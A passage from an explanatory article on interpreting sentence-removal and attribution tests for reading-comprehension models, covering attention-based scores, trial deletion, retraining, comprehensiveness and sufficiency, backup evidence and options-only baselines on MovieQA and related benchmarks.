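| Coronation in Gondor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

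The coronation sentence gets the highest average attention across heads, although the head that matters attends almost entirely to the Shire sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that earlier work found attention-based methods accurate at identifying the influential parts of a text for some language models and very inaccurate for others.

Their own method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. For a given part of the text, such as a sentence, it adds up each head's attention to the tokens in that part and averages over the tokens of the answer. It then multiplies the result by a coefficient for that head and adds up the products:

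score of a sentence = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to the sentence)

If the coefficients in the example were 1 for head A and 0.1 for each of the others, the Shire sentence would score 0.72 and the coronation sentence 0.21. To learn the coefficients, the researchers delete random parts of many texts, record how each deletion changes the probability of the model's original answer, and fit the coefficients to predict those changes. They do this once per model and can then score new texts without deleting anything.

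One of their measures of success is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the highest-scoring parts are deleted. If the parts are sentences and only the top one is deleted, this is a sentence-removal test scored by probability instead of accuracy. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every text, and it took several times less computation. Attention in these language models therefore contains enough information to predict the effect of deletion, but finding out which heads to read requires deletion experiments.

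Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how well attention identifies the tokens that matter to a prediction in seven smaller language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that attention ranked highest, deleted the rest, and checked how much of the model's original prediction score remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size and counted how many the attention set beat. Their experiment measures sufficiency (whether the selected tokens are enough by themselves) rather than necessity.

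If attention were no better than chance, this win rate would be about 50%. Across four English tasks it ranged from 44% to 95%, and it was below 50% in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task. On long film reviews, Qwen 2.5 reached 95% and Llama 3.1 only 53%. The win rate also depended on how the researchers removed text. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% when they deleted the remaining tokens and 43% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of about 77% on the same task with either method.

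Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether attention that agrees with people is more likely to identify what the model needs. For three of the models, they compared the overlap between highly ranked tokens and words marked by human annotators with the win rate on the same examples, and found no detectable correlation. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak one, and results for single words in a classification task may not carry over to sentences in a film plot. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a figure like the 71% overlap on MovieQA as a measure of what the model uses.

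A different experiment suggests why the size of an attention weight can be uninformative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the mention of the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. An attention weight determines how much of a token's vector a head passes on, but the effect on the output also depends on what the vector contains and what later layers do with it.

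### Choosing the target by trial deletion

An alternative to using attention is to delete each sentence in turn and see which deletion changes the output most. He, Shi and Wu (2022) used this method in *U3E* to find evidence sentences without annotators. They train a model to answer questions, measure how much each deletion changes the model's score for the correct answer, and take the sentence with the largest change as the evidence.

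In one example, translated from Chinese, the question is what relationship two speakers might have. A method that looks for similar word vectors selected "Yes, it's been more than ten years since we saw each other." Trial deletion selected the reply, "But you haven't changed at all, just like when you were in college", which indicates that they were students together.

To test the method on a larger scale, He and colleagues used it to label evidence in the training set of a multiple-choice dataset and trained a second model on these labels. The evidence this model picked for new questions scored 68.8 out of 100 when compared with human annotations, against 65.5 for a model trained on labels from word vectors. With a larger network, the scores were 76.4 and 68.0. They did not compare trial deletion with attention, so we can't tell from these results which would choose better targets for a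 removal test.

To test reliance, the method would also need to rank only the sentences whose deletion makes the right answer less likely. He et al. count a change in either direction, so a misleading sentence can rank first if deleting it makes the right answer more likely.

Trial deletion takes a lot of computation. A plot of 35 sentences needs 36 runs per question, one of them on the full plot, or about 70,000 runs for a single model on the MovieQA validation questions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a way to estimate the effect of deleting each token with less computation. Its method gives every token a weight that can vary continuously between included and deleted, estimates all the effects together, and computes exactly only a few that are hard to estimate. Making the estimates ten times more precise takes about ten times as much computation, compared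 with a hundred times for a more direct version of the technique.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that companies offering models only through an online interface typically provide neither the internal signals that attention methods need nor the full probabilities that standard deletion scores need. An experimenter can still delete sentences and see whether the answer changes, but this is a much coarser measure.

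The same work shows that deletion scores are unreliable when a text repeats a fact, because every copy then gets a low score. Attention has the opposite weakness, since the sentence it ranks first may have made no difference to the answer.

Even without repetition, a deletion score doesn't establish where an answer came from, because a passage can make a claim more probable when the model would have produced the claim without it. Abbas and colleagues tried to use such scores to tell whether a claim came from a retrieved passage or from the model's parametric memory. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A more elaborate method with 64 random deletions per claim reached only 0.51 on one of these models.

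Choosing the sentence whose deletion does the most damage also makes a large drop harder to interpret. Suppose that deleting any sentence has a 2% chance of making a right answer wrong, independently of the others. Deleting one sentence chosen in advance would turn 2% of right answers wrong, but trying all 35 and reporting the most damaging would raise that to 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%, even if none of them were evidence. Choosing by attention avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on the effects of deletion.

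## What a large accuracy drop does and does not prove

The step from "accuracy fell" to "the model relies on the correct evidence" takes three premises:

1. The test deleted the evidence sentence.
2. Accuracy fell because the model lost what the sentence said, and not because the deletion left it with an unusual passage.
3. A model that needs the sentence uses it as evidence, which means working out from its content that the answer is right.

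In the 2018 test, the deletions missed the evidence for about 29% of the questions, but they removed it often enough to account for much of the drop. The other two premises are harder to settle. People who interpret the size of a drop often also assume that a larger drop means a better reader and that a small one means the model did not use the sentence.

### Dependence without comprehension

A crude program could show the same drop. Suppose it scores each candidate answer by the most content words that any one sentence shares with the question and that candidate, counting "marries" as a match for "marry", and picks the candidate with the highest score. In the excerpt about Sam and Rosie, the second sentence contains "Sam", "marries", "Rosie" and "Shire", so the Shire scores 4, every other candidate scores 3, and the program answers correctly. If we delete that sentence, only the coronation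 is left. Gondor then scores 1, the others score 0, and the program answers Gondor.

This program depends completely on the evidence sentence but doesn't understand it. It would give the same answer if the sentence said that Sam never marries Rosie in the Shire. We can also easily fool it by adding the meaningless string "Sam marry Rosie Grey Havens" to the end of the plot. The Grey Havens then score 5 and become its answer, even though the evidence sentence is still there.

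Blohm and colleagues did much the same thing to their networks. They added a string of ten words to the end of each plot, starting with common English words. They then went through the string word by word, trying out replacements from a fixed pool and keeping whichever one most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer. The resulting strings were ungrammatical and so very unlikely to contradict the right answer. The search takes a lot of computation, so they ran it on 200 random validation questions, for only two rounds. The accuracies are averages over nine models:

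| Pool of words for the added string | CNN | RNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| No string added | 76.87% | 81.11% |
| Common words | 73.38% | 79.94% |
| Common words and the question's words | 57.39% | 68.05% |
| Common words, the question's words and the wrong answers' words | 13.61% | 23.22% |

When the pool included words from the wrong answers, the CNN scored below chance, presumably because the string steered it towards a particular wrong answer. The losses of 63 and 58 points are larger than those from deleting the highest-attention sentence, even though the evidence was still in the plot. Strings tuned against one type of network also reduced the other type's accuracy to about 22%, so both types share the weakness.

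Blohm and colleagues suspect the networks might just be matching learned patterns. That seems plausible, but the attack searches for the most harmful string it can find. It therefore shows what can override the evidence, and the networks may process an ordinary plot differently. Their matching is also more flexible than the crude program's, since replacing common words in the questions with synonyms hardly affected the networks.

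A separate case study shows a limit of this flexibility. A human evaluator correctly answered all 50 questions in a sample that the CNN models had got wrong, and judged that 60% required an inference from one wording to another. In one plot, three friends record themselves as they "display telekinetic abilities", and the correct answer to what they record is "Moving objects with their mind". This is easy for someone who knows the word "telekinetic", but the two phrases share no words. Because the sample included only questions the models had got wrong, it illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how common that error is overall.

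Deleting a sentence removes its words and its meaning together, so the accuracy drop can't show which of the two a network was using.

### Whether deletion makes the passage unusual

Networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike those they were trained on, as an image-recognition experiment shows. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) started with a network that correctly classified 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to classify most images, so the first network's drop in accuracy did not show that the missing pixels were necessary.

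A film plot that has lost one of its 35 sentences is much less strange. The remaining sentences are still grammatical, and fans leave different things out of their summaries anyway. But the annotators wrote each question from a paragraph of the plot, so the evidence was always present during training. The network was never trained on a question that its plot did not answer, so nothing in its training determined what it should do with one.

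Another attack by Blohm and colleagues provides a partial check. They kept the highest-attention sentence but replaced its highest-attention words with random words from the MovieQA vocabulary. Replacing one word lowered accuracy a good deal. Replacing ten, about half of an average sentence, lowered it to about 30% for both types of network, close to the 32% after deletion. The plot kept all its sentences and the altered sentence kept its length, so a shorter plot or a gap between neighbouring sentences can't explain the fall.

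Exchanging ten random words turns a sentence into nonsense, which makes the input unusual in a different way. In the distractor experiment, Blohm and colleagues also measured accuracy with the ten-word strings before tuning them. The untuned strings lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 points for the CNN and 0.06 for the RNN-LSTM, so nonsense at the end of a plot barely affects accuracy. Nonsense in the sentence with the most attention might do more damage, and the researchers report no run in which they exchanged words in some other sentence. Still, deleting the sentence and scrambling it led to nearly the same accuracy. The simplest explanation is that both removed the words that connected the plot with the question and the answer. One of the researchers also tried the task on 20 of the scrambled plots and did much worse once more than five words had changed, so the exchange destroyed information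 that people need too.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter ranks the parts of each input by their supposed importance, removes the highest-ranked share from every training and test example, and trains new networks from scratch on what is left. If the ranking is good, these networks should do worse than networks trained after the same amount is removed at random.

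They illustrated the difference with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 measurements carried any information. They ranked the 12 useless measurements first, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless measurements, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until they had removed 75% of the measurements and reached the informative ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes ROAR as computationally demanding but "one of the more defensible" criteria, because it controls for the change in the inputs.

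The objection is that retraining produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed parts were very likely informative to the original network too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) treats the new network as a surrogate and notes that conclusions drawn from it might not hold for the original. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR identifies what matters for a model's accuracy in general, not for any specific prediction.

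Suppose someone also deleted the target sentence from all the training film plots and trained new networks. If the new networks scored 60%, the rest of the plots would contain useful clues that the original networks, which scored 32%, had not learned to use. The original networks would still depend on the deleted sentence as much as before. If the new networks also scored 32%, the rest of the plot would seem to offer little to a network of this design. In both cases, we would mainly learn about the plots.

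Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection most sharply. They argue that the cause of a drop in a single trained model is not in doubt, because the experimenter changed the input and this changed the prediction. How the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

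They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model has learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in that data, the score also depends on the model's random starting values and on choices its designers made for other reasons. Averaging nine models, as Blohm and colleagues did, evens out the effect of the starting values but not the effect of the design choices.

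Hase and colleagues' own solution is to train the model on ordinary texts together with copies that have most of their words removed. They then use this same model for both the task and the deletion tests, so there is no surrogate. This training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most damaging deletions that a random search could find lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 56 points after ordinary training, but by 32 points after the special training.

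Some of that difference may come from unfamiliar inputs, and some from the training itself, which pairs a stripped text with the original right answer and so rewards the model for reaching that answer from whatever is left. A network trained on film plots without their evidence sentences would learn to guess well, if necessary from the candidate answers alone. Its accuracy would then drop less, even if it still took the answer from the evidence sentence whenever there was one.

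An easier precaution is to compare the result with random deletion. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained a model on single sentences from film reviews and then tested it on full-length IMDB reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of removing the words with the most attention rose from 0.22 on the familiar sentences to 0.34 on the longer reviews, while the effect of removing random words rose from 0.19 to 0.23. Unfamiliar text can apparently make any deletion look more important, so they recommend judging a method by how far it exceeds the random result.

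### What the size of the drop measures

A perfect reader who knows nothing about a film except what the plot says would answer every question correctly when given the full plot. If the sole evidence sentence were removed, the reader would have to guess, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 20%. This 80-point drop is much larger than that of any of the Stuttgart networks. A reader who had memorised all the films would show no drop, and neither would a network that had learned nothing and always guessed.

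The human score in Blohm and colleagues' study supports the same point. With the evidence removed, a member of their team scored 55% on 20 questions. If that person would have answered nearly all of them correctly from the full plots, as the readers in Sood and colleagues' study did, the drop was about 45 points, compared with 48 and 49 for the average networks. The comparison is rough, because the standard error of the human score is about 11 points with so few questions. Still, the networks were left with only about 32%, so similar drops don't mean similar reading ability.

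A model's starting accuracy also limits how far it can drop. Wang and Jiang's two unsuccessful networks scored 31.6% on full plots, less than 12 points above guessing. One could correct for this by dividing each reader's drop by its original advantage over guessing. By that measure, the average CNN lost about four fifths of its advantage, the researcher a little over half, and the perfect reader all of it. Whether a large loss is a bad sign depends on whether the remaining text still allowed an answer.

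### Backup evidence

Suppose that the summary about Sam and Rosie contained a second relevant sentence near the end: "Years after their wedding in the Shire, Sam and Rosie have two children." A model might then give the right answer these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Text given to the model | Probability of "the Shire" |
|---|---|
| Full summary | 0.95 |
| Original evidence sentence deleted | 0.91 |
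| Later sentence deleted | 0.93 |
| Both deleted | 0.20 |

The leave-one-out score of a part of the input is the fall in probability when that part is deleted. Here the two sentences score only 0.04 and 0.02, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.75. The model's answer depends heavily on the fact, and the individual scores are low because either sentence can supply it when the other is deleted. In an ordinary removal test, this question would add nothing to the accuracy drop, because the model still answers correctly whichever of the two sentences is deleted. The deletions also don't show which sentence the model used.

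How much this matters depends on the texts. In Yuan and colleagues' main sample of questions about long illustrated documents, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the listed evidence. Among questions about financial reports, 14 out of 26 did. They also tried ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of text and fits a linear formula to the effects. When a fact had a copy, ContextCite divided the credit, so the listed evidence received only about a third of the score it received when there was no copy, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single statement normally does.

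Treating a small effect as proof that a model ignored its evidence can lead a system to withhold correct answers. One technique masks the part of a document that a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer doesn't change. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed evidence, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers when there was a copy of that evidence, compared with 16% when they had found no copy.

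The remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. In Yuan and colleagues' automatic version, a model writes down the fact a region states, and the procedure searches the document for other places that might state it. The model then checks each place, and the procedure masks all those that pass. Across three models, 76% to 86% of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed evidence was masked, compared with 32% to 38% when the detected copies were masked as well.

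Deleting evidence from a passage does not remove the answer from the model's parametric memory, however. Abbas and colleagues identified answers that models had taken from retrieved passages by changing a value in the passages and checking that the answer changed with it. When they asked the same questions without any passages, the models still produced the original value in 10% to 60% of these cases, depending on the model. Removing the passages left those answers unchanged, even though the models used the passages when they had them. Abbas and colleagues point out that deletion withdraws the passage's support for every possible answer at once. It therefore doesn't test which answer a model gives when the passage conflicts with its memory.

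### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A second measurement, in which the model gets only the selected evidence, can separate some of these cases. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer, defined two scores:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

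Here *x* is the full input, *r* is the selected evidence, *j* is the answer the model chose on the full input, and *m*(…)ⱼ is the probability the model gives that answer. High comprehensiveness means the model needed the evidence. Low sufficiency is better, because it means the evidence alone keeps the probability almost as high as the full text does. If *r* is a single sentence, its comprehensiveness equals its leave-one-out score.

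Unlike the accuracy drop, comprehensiveness is measured on the answer the model chose, whether or not that answer is right, and it includes changes in probability that are too small to change the choice. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40, but the answer still counts as correct.

The next table applies both scores to the question about Sam and Rosie, again with invented probabilities for "the Shire". In the third row, the text is "The Hobbits return to the Shire. There Sam marries Rosie Cotton", and the target is the second sentence.

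| Situation | Full text | Target deleted | Target alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target states where they marry | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Another sentence repeats it | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Place and wedding are in separate sentences | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The model remembers the story | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

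Comprehensiveness alone would show that the model needs the target sentence both when the fact is stated only once and when the target says "there" and a separate sentence names the place. Sufficiency distinguishes these cases, because the target is not enough on its own when "there" could be anywhere. But sufficiency alone would not distinguish a repeated fact from one stated once, since the target is enough in both cases. Comprehensiveness shows that the target is necessary only when the fact is not repeated.

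The two scores still don't show whether the model found the answer elsewhere in the text or remembered it. To test this, one could give the model only the part about the coronation in Gondor. A model that remembers the story would still answer "the Shire", even though nothing in that part supports the answer.

Both scores need to be compared with scores for randomly selected text, because their level depends on the model. DeYoung and colleagues made this comparison on MultiRC, whose questions require information from several sentences. They deleted between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.036, and deleting random words lowered it by 0.029. Choosing words by attention instead of at random therefore added only 0.007 to the drop.

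Unusual inputs are a greater problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. Cutting a 35-sentence plot to one sentence changes it far more than deleting one sentence does. In the Stuttgart networks, the remaining sentence would also receive a sentence-attention weight of 1 regardless of its content, because the weights must add up to 1.

A model can also keep its answer when the words left in the question make no sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question, about a passage on Nikola Tesla, was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they had cut it to the single word "did", the model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence in that answer had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

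On this dataset the shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. People's scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they had to answer the shortened questions, while the model's answers were unchanged by design. Feng and colleagues shortened the questions and left the passages whole, so the experiment does not measure whether a sentence in a passage is sufficient to answer a question. But it does show that an unchanged answer does not prove that the remaining text supports it. After further training that rewarded uncertainty on shortened questions, the average length of the shortened questions rose to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal ones. This suggests that overconfidence was part of the reason the model had kept its answers.

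### When the scores disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank the same pieces of evidence in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. An input has four parts, and the model gives its answer a probability of 1.00 when it has all of them. Two explanations each select a pair of parts:

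| Selected evidence | Probability with the pair deleted | Probability with the pair alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Parts 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Parts 3 and 4 are the better choice by comprehensiveness, and parts 2 and 3 by sufficiency. Both rows describe the same model and input, with no measurement error.

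Such conflicts also occur with real models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations that do best on one deletion measure, the share of words one must remove before the decision changes, may have the worst sufficiency. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, discusses evidence that becomes more sufficient but less comprehensive, the pattern that backup evidence produces. It interprets this pattern to mean that the evidence works as a justification by itself, but the model could have reached the same prediction from other cues.

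Shanklin and colleagues think it would be a mistake to look for one correct score. Highlighting a sentence may mean that the answer depends on it or that it is enough for the answer, and one has to decide which is being claimed before choosing a test. Blohm and colleagues' claim that their networks focus on the correct sentence is closer to the first, so deletion was a reasonable way to test it. To show that the sentence was enough, they would have had to give the networks that sentence without the rest of the plot, and they report no such run.

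## How a model can still answer when the sentence is gone

With the evidence sentence deleted, the Stuttgart networks still answered about 32% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Two very different ways of answering would produce this score.

A model might know some of the answers and guess the rest. If it knows a share *k* of them and otherwise picks one of the five candidates at random, its accuracy is *k* + 0.20(1 − *k*). Setting this equal to 0.32 gives

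*k* = (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.15

On the 1,958 validation questions, such a model would know about 294 answers and get another 333 right by luck.

Alternatively, a model might not identify any answer outright but still reject some candidates on every question. If it never rejects the right answer and picks at random among the rest, an accuracy of 0.32 means that it is choosing from about 3.1 candidates (1/0.32), so it has rejected about two of the five. A model could also score 32% by combining both abilities, for example by identifying the answer outright on 9% of the questions and rejecting one candidate on each of the others.

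The nine models' votes don't show which explanation is right, because both predict scores close to the real ensembles'. If all nine can answer the same 15% of the questions and guess independently on the rest, the vote is right on that 15% and on a fifth of the others, which is again 32%. If all nine rule out the same two candidates, each of the other three is equally likely to win the vote, and the ensemble is right a third of the time. So voting can fail to help even when the right answers aren't concentrated on certain questions, provided the wrong votes don't fall evenly on all four wrong candidates.

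The probabilities on individual questions would distinguish a model that knows 15% of the answers from one that always rejects two candidates. Liusie and Raina (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, proposed a suitable measure for this, the expected number of options, which shows how far a model without the passage can narrow a question down. It would be close to one on the questions the first model knows and close to five on the others, but about three on every question for the second model. Blohm and colleagues published only accuracies, so one has to judge how plausible each possible route to an answer is.

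### Evidence that the deletion missed

For some questions, the evidence was probably still there. On 15.1% of all questions, the average CNN model had answered correctly with some other sentence ranked above the evidence. Suppose that all these answers survived and that the model guessed on everything else. Its accuracy would be

15.1 + 0.20 × 84.9 = 32.1%

The CNN models actually averaged 31.59%. For the RNN-LSTM, the same sum gives 33.5%, against an actual 32.61%.

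The match is partly luck. A network may not guess evenly once the evidence is gone, and if the plot now mentions only Gondor, it may favour Gondor. Some of the deleted sentences probably also supported the answer although no annotator had marked them, so deleting them would have lowered accuracy. Still, the test's failures to remove the evidence sentence could account for most of the remaining accuracy without any clever reading by the networks. Separate figures for the questions that did lose their evidence sentence would show how much is left to explain.

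### Clues in other sentences

Blohm and colleagues report that other plot sentences sometimes helped the networks. These sentences don't have to state the answer to be useful. For example, a later line about Sam and Rosie raising their children in the Shire wouldn't say where they married, but it would make the Shire a likely answer.

The best evidence that plots contain such clues comes from the researcher who scored 55% on 20 questions without the evidence sentence. With a lot of time and effort, the researcher worked out nine of the 11 right answers with reasonable confidence from information scattered across the plot. The other two were guesses. Since 11 of the 20 questions had to be guessed, that is a success rate of 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five candidates. The result fits a reader who knows some answers and guesses the rest.

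With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 55% runs from about 34% to 74%, and its lower end is barely above the networks' 32%. The tests also removed different sentences: the one containing the answer for the researcher, and the one with the most attention for the networks. The networks therefore still had the evidence for more than a quarter of the questions, but scored lower. If nine out of 20 is typical, a patient reader could work out nearly half of the answers from the rest of the plot, and the networks failed to use most of these clues.

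Researchers have studied partial evidence more systematically with multi-hop questions, which require a reader to combine several facts. For the invented question "In which region did Frodo's gardener marry?", one sentence says that Sam is Frodo's gardener, and another says that Sam marries in the Shire. If the passage mentions only one wedding, a model can answer from the wedding sentence alone, and deleting the sentence about the gardener makes no difference.

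*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) calls this disconnected reasoning and describes a test for it. The experimenter splits the supporting facts into two groups and runs the model twice, leaving out a different group each time. If a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the right answer, such as taking the answer with the higher score, the model didn't need to connect the facts. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the idea to models that judge whether a document supports a claim. It deletes one sentence from every set of evidence sentences, so the document should no longer be enough to support the claim, and checks whether the model changes its verdict.

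Language models also take such shortcuts with facts they recall from training. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) discusses cases where a model answers a multi-hop question correctly but fails a question about one of the steps. Its experiments suggest that such direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. In one study covered by the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), performance fell by nearly a factor of three without these direct associations. A right answer to a multi-hop question is therefore weak evidence that the model used all the facts, even when they are all in the text.

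### Cues in the question and the candidate answers

A model can also beat chance without the plot. Tapaswi and colleagues tried several crude rules on the MovieQA validation questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 25.3%, because long wrong answers are hard to make convincing, and always choosing the shortest scored 14.6%. The best rule chose the answer most similar to the other four and scored 28.1%, perhaps because annotators tended to write wrong answers as variations on the right one.

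People did about as well as these rules. Tapaswi and colleagues gave 200 questions without the story to online workers. Ten workers answered each question, and they scored 27.6%. Some questions identify the film by naming a character such as Darth Vader. On the 135 that don't, the workers scored 24.7%.

Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, reported a much higher figure of about 50%. Their model averages the word vectors of the question and of each candidate, applies one learned adjustment, and picks the candidate most similar to the question. It never reads a plot when it answers. But its accuracy on validation questions depended almost entirely on the text used to train the word vectors:

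| Text behind the word vectors | Accuracy without the plot |
|---|---|
| Google News articles | 20.31% |
| Plots of films outside the training and validation sets | 18.17% |
| Plots of the training films | 19.30% |
| Plots of the validation films | 41.98% |
| Plots of the training and validation films | 49.88% |

Accuracy stays at chance unless the word vectors are trained on the plots of the films that the questions are about. This kind of training places words close together if they occur near each other in the text. One question asks where a plane makes an emergency landing on the way to Las Vegas, and the plot says that it lands in Casper, Wyoming. Training on that plot places "Casper" close to the words of the question before the question is asked. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, object that the vectors indirectly give the model information from the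 plot, and the table supports this objection.

Their own experiment avoids most of this problem. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on MovieQA questions and candidates without plots, and it scored 37.33%. This is an options-only baseline, the accuracy of a model given the question and the candidates but no passage. When they also removed the question, it still scored 34.16%. When they trained only the layers on top of the pretrained network, it scored 22.52%, so the model could not easily use the cues without further training of the network itself.

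The model learned some of the question writers' habits. In a similar dataset about television series, where Yang and colleagues knew who had written each question, accuracy usually fell when the test questions came from someone whose questions were not in the training set. After training on the television questions, RoBERTa scored 33.45% on MovieQA, keeping more than three quarters of its advantage over guessing. This result is less clear-cut than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a model's tricks from one dataset don't work on another. The model may also have learned something about how stories tend to go. On MovieQA, it was over ten points better at "why" and "how" questions than at "who", "what" and "where" questions, such as the one about Sam and Rosie.

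Yang and colleagues' model reached 34% accuracy from the candidates alone, more than the 32% that the Stuttgart networks kept after the deletion. The networks' remaining accuracy therefore need not come from the passage. It need not come from elimination either, because Yang and colleagues' model scored each candidate separately and could not compare them.

It is unclear whether the Stuttgart networks picked up the same cues. Their only information about a candidate answer comes from comparing it with the plot, which should make the answer's wording harder to exploit. One test would be to give each trained network the plot of the wrong film and count how many questions it still gets right. Blohm and colleagues don't report such a test.

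#### Options-only results for language models

Current language models can do far more with a list of candidate answers. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the candidates from three knowledge tests without the questions. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test in which most questions have four candidates.

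Balepur and colleagues then examined 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled relevant facts, rejected false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% if it answered incorrectly. They treat this as soft evidence because a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It does suggest that a high score without the question doesn't always mean the candidates are badly written.

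The candidates can also contain clues to the right answer that a model doesn't use. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the candidates alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten candidates per question, it reached 41%. Without this training, the same model scored 23% when asked to choose. On the older MMLU, which has four candidates per question, the trained model reached 39%, where guessing gives 25%. By the formula for *k*, the trained model's scores are equivalent to knowing 34% of the answers on MMLU-Pro and 19% on MMLU, so MMLU's candidates reveal less. Another language model wrote the extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, which seem to have made the right ones easier to spot.

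Models can also answer many reading-exam questions without the passage. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), a model given the passages scored 86.8% on the English exam questions in RACE++, and a model trained without the passages scored 59.4%. On Cambridge exams at the advanced C1 level, the scores were 56.9% and 51.4%. Since removing the whole C1 passage lowered the score by only 5.5 points, deleting one sentence could hardly have caused a large drop.

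A model can also answer from subject knowledge, even without cues in the question's wording. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all of the evidence passages from yes/no questions about biomedicine, and language models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance, measured by AUROC. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore think the models were answering from biomedical knowledge.

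### Answer elimination

In Blohm and colleagues' case study of 50 questions that the CNN models had got wrong, a human evaluator with the full plots needed elimination and rules of thumb for 44% of the questions. Blohm and colleagues present no evidence that the networks answered by elimination.

One of these questions asks where New Penzance is. In the plot, it is a New England island, but the right answer is "Off the coast of North Carolina", which the evaluator chose only because the other candidates seemed less likely. Since the networks had failed on all 50 questions, the 44% is a sign that they lacked this ability to eliminate unlikely answers. Blohm and colleagues call the networks "inefficient at keyword elimination" and recommend building elimination into future systems.

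The networks are also limited by design to scoring each candidate without comparing it with the others. They can still give a low score to a candidate that has no match in the plot, which works like elimination as long as the right answer has a match. In the shortened excerpt about the coronation, rejecting every place the text doesn't mention would leave Gondor.

Language models read all the candidates together, so they can compare them. Early models were poor at explicit elimination. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) gave models questions with two candidates and asked for either the right answer or the wrong one. With only two candidates, the tasks are logically equivalent, but every model did worse on all four datasets when asked for the wrong answer. The smaller models often scored below chance on that task, while the larger ones came closer to their accuracy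 at naming the right answer.

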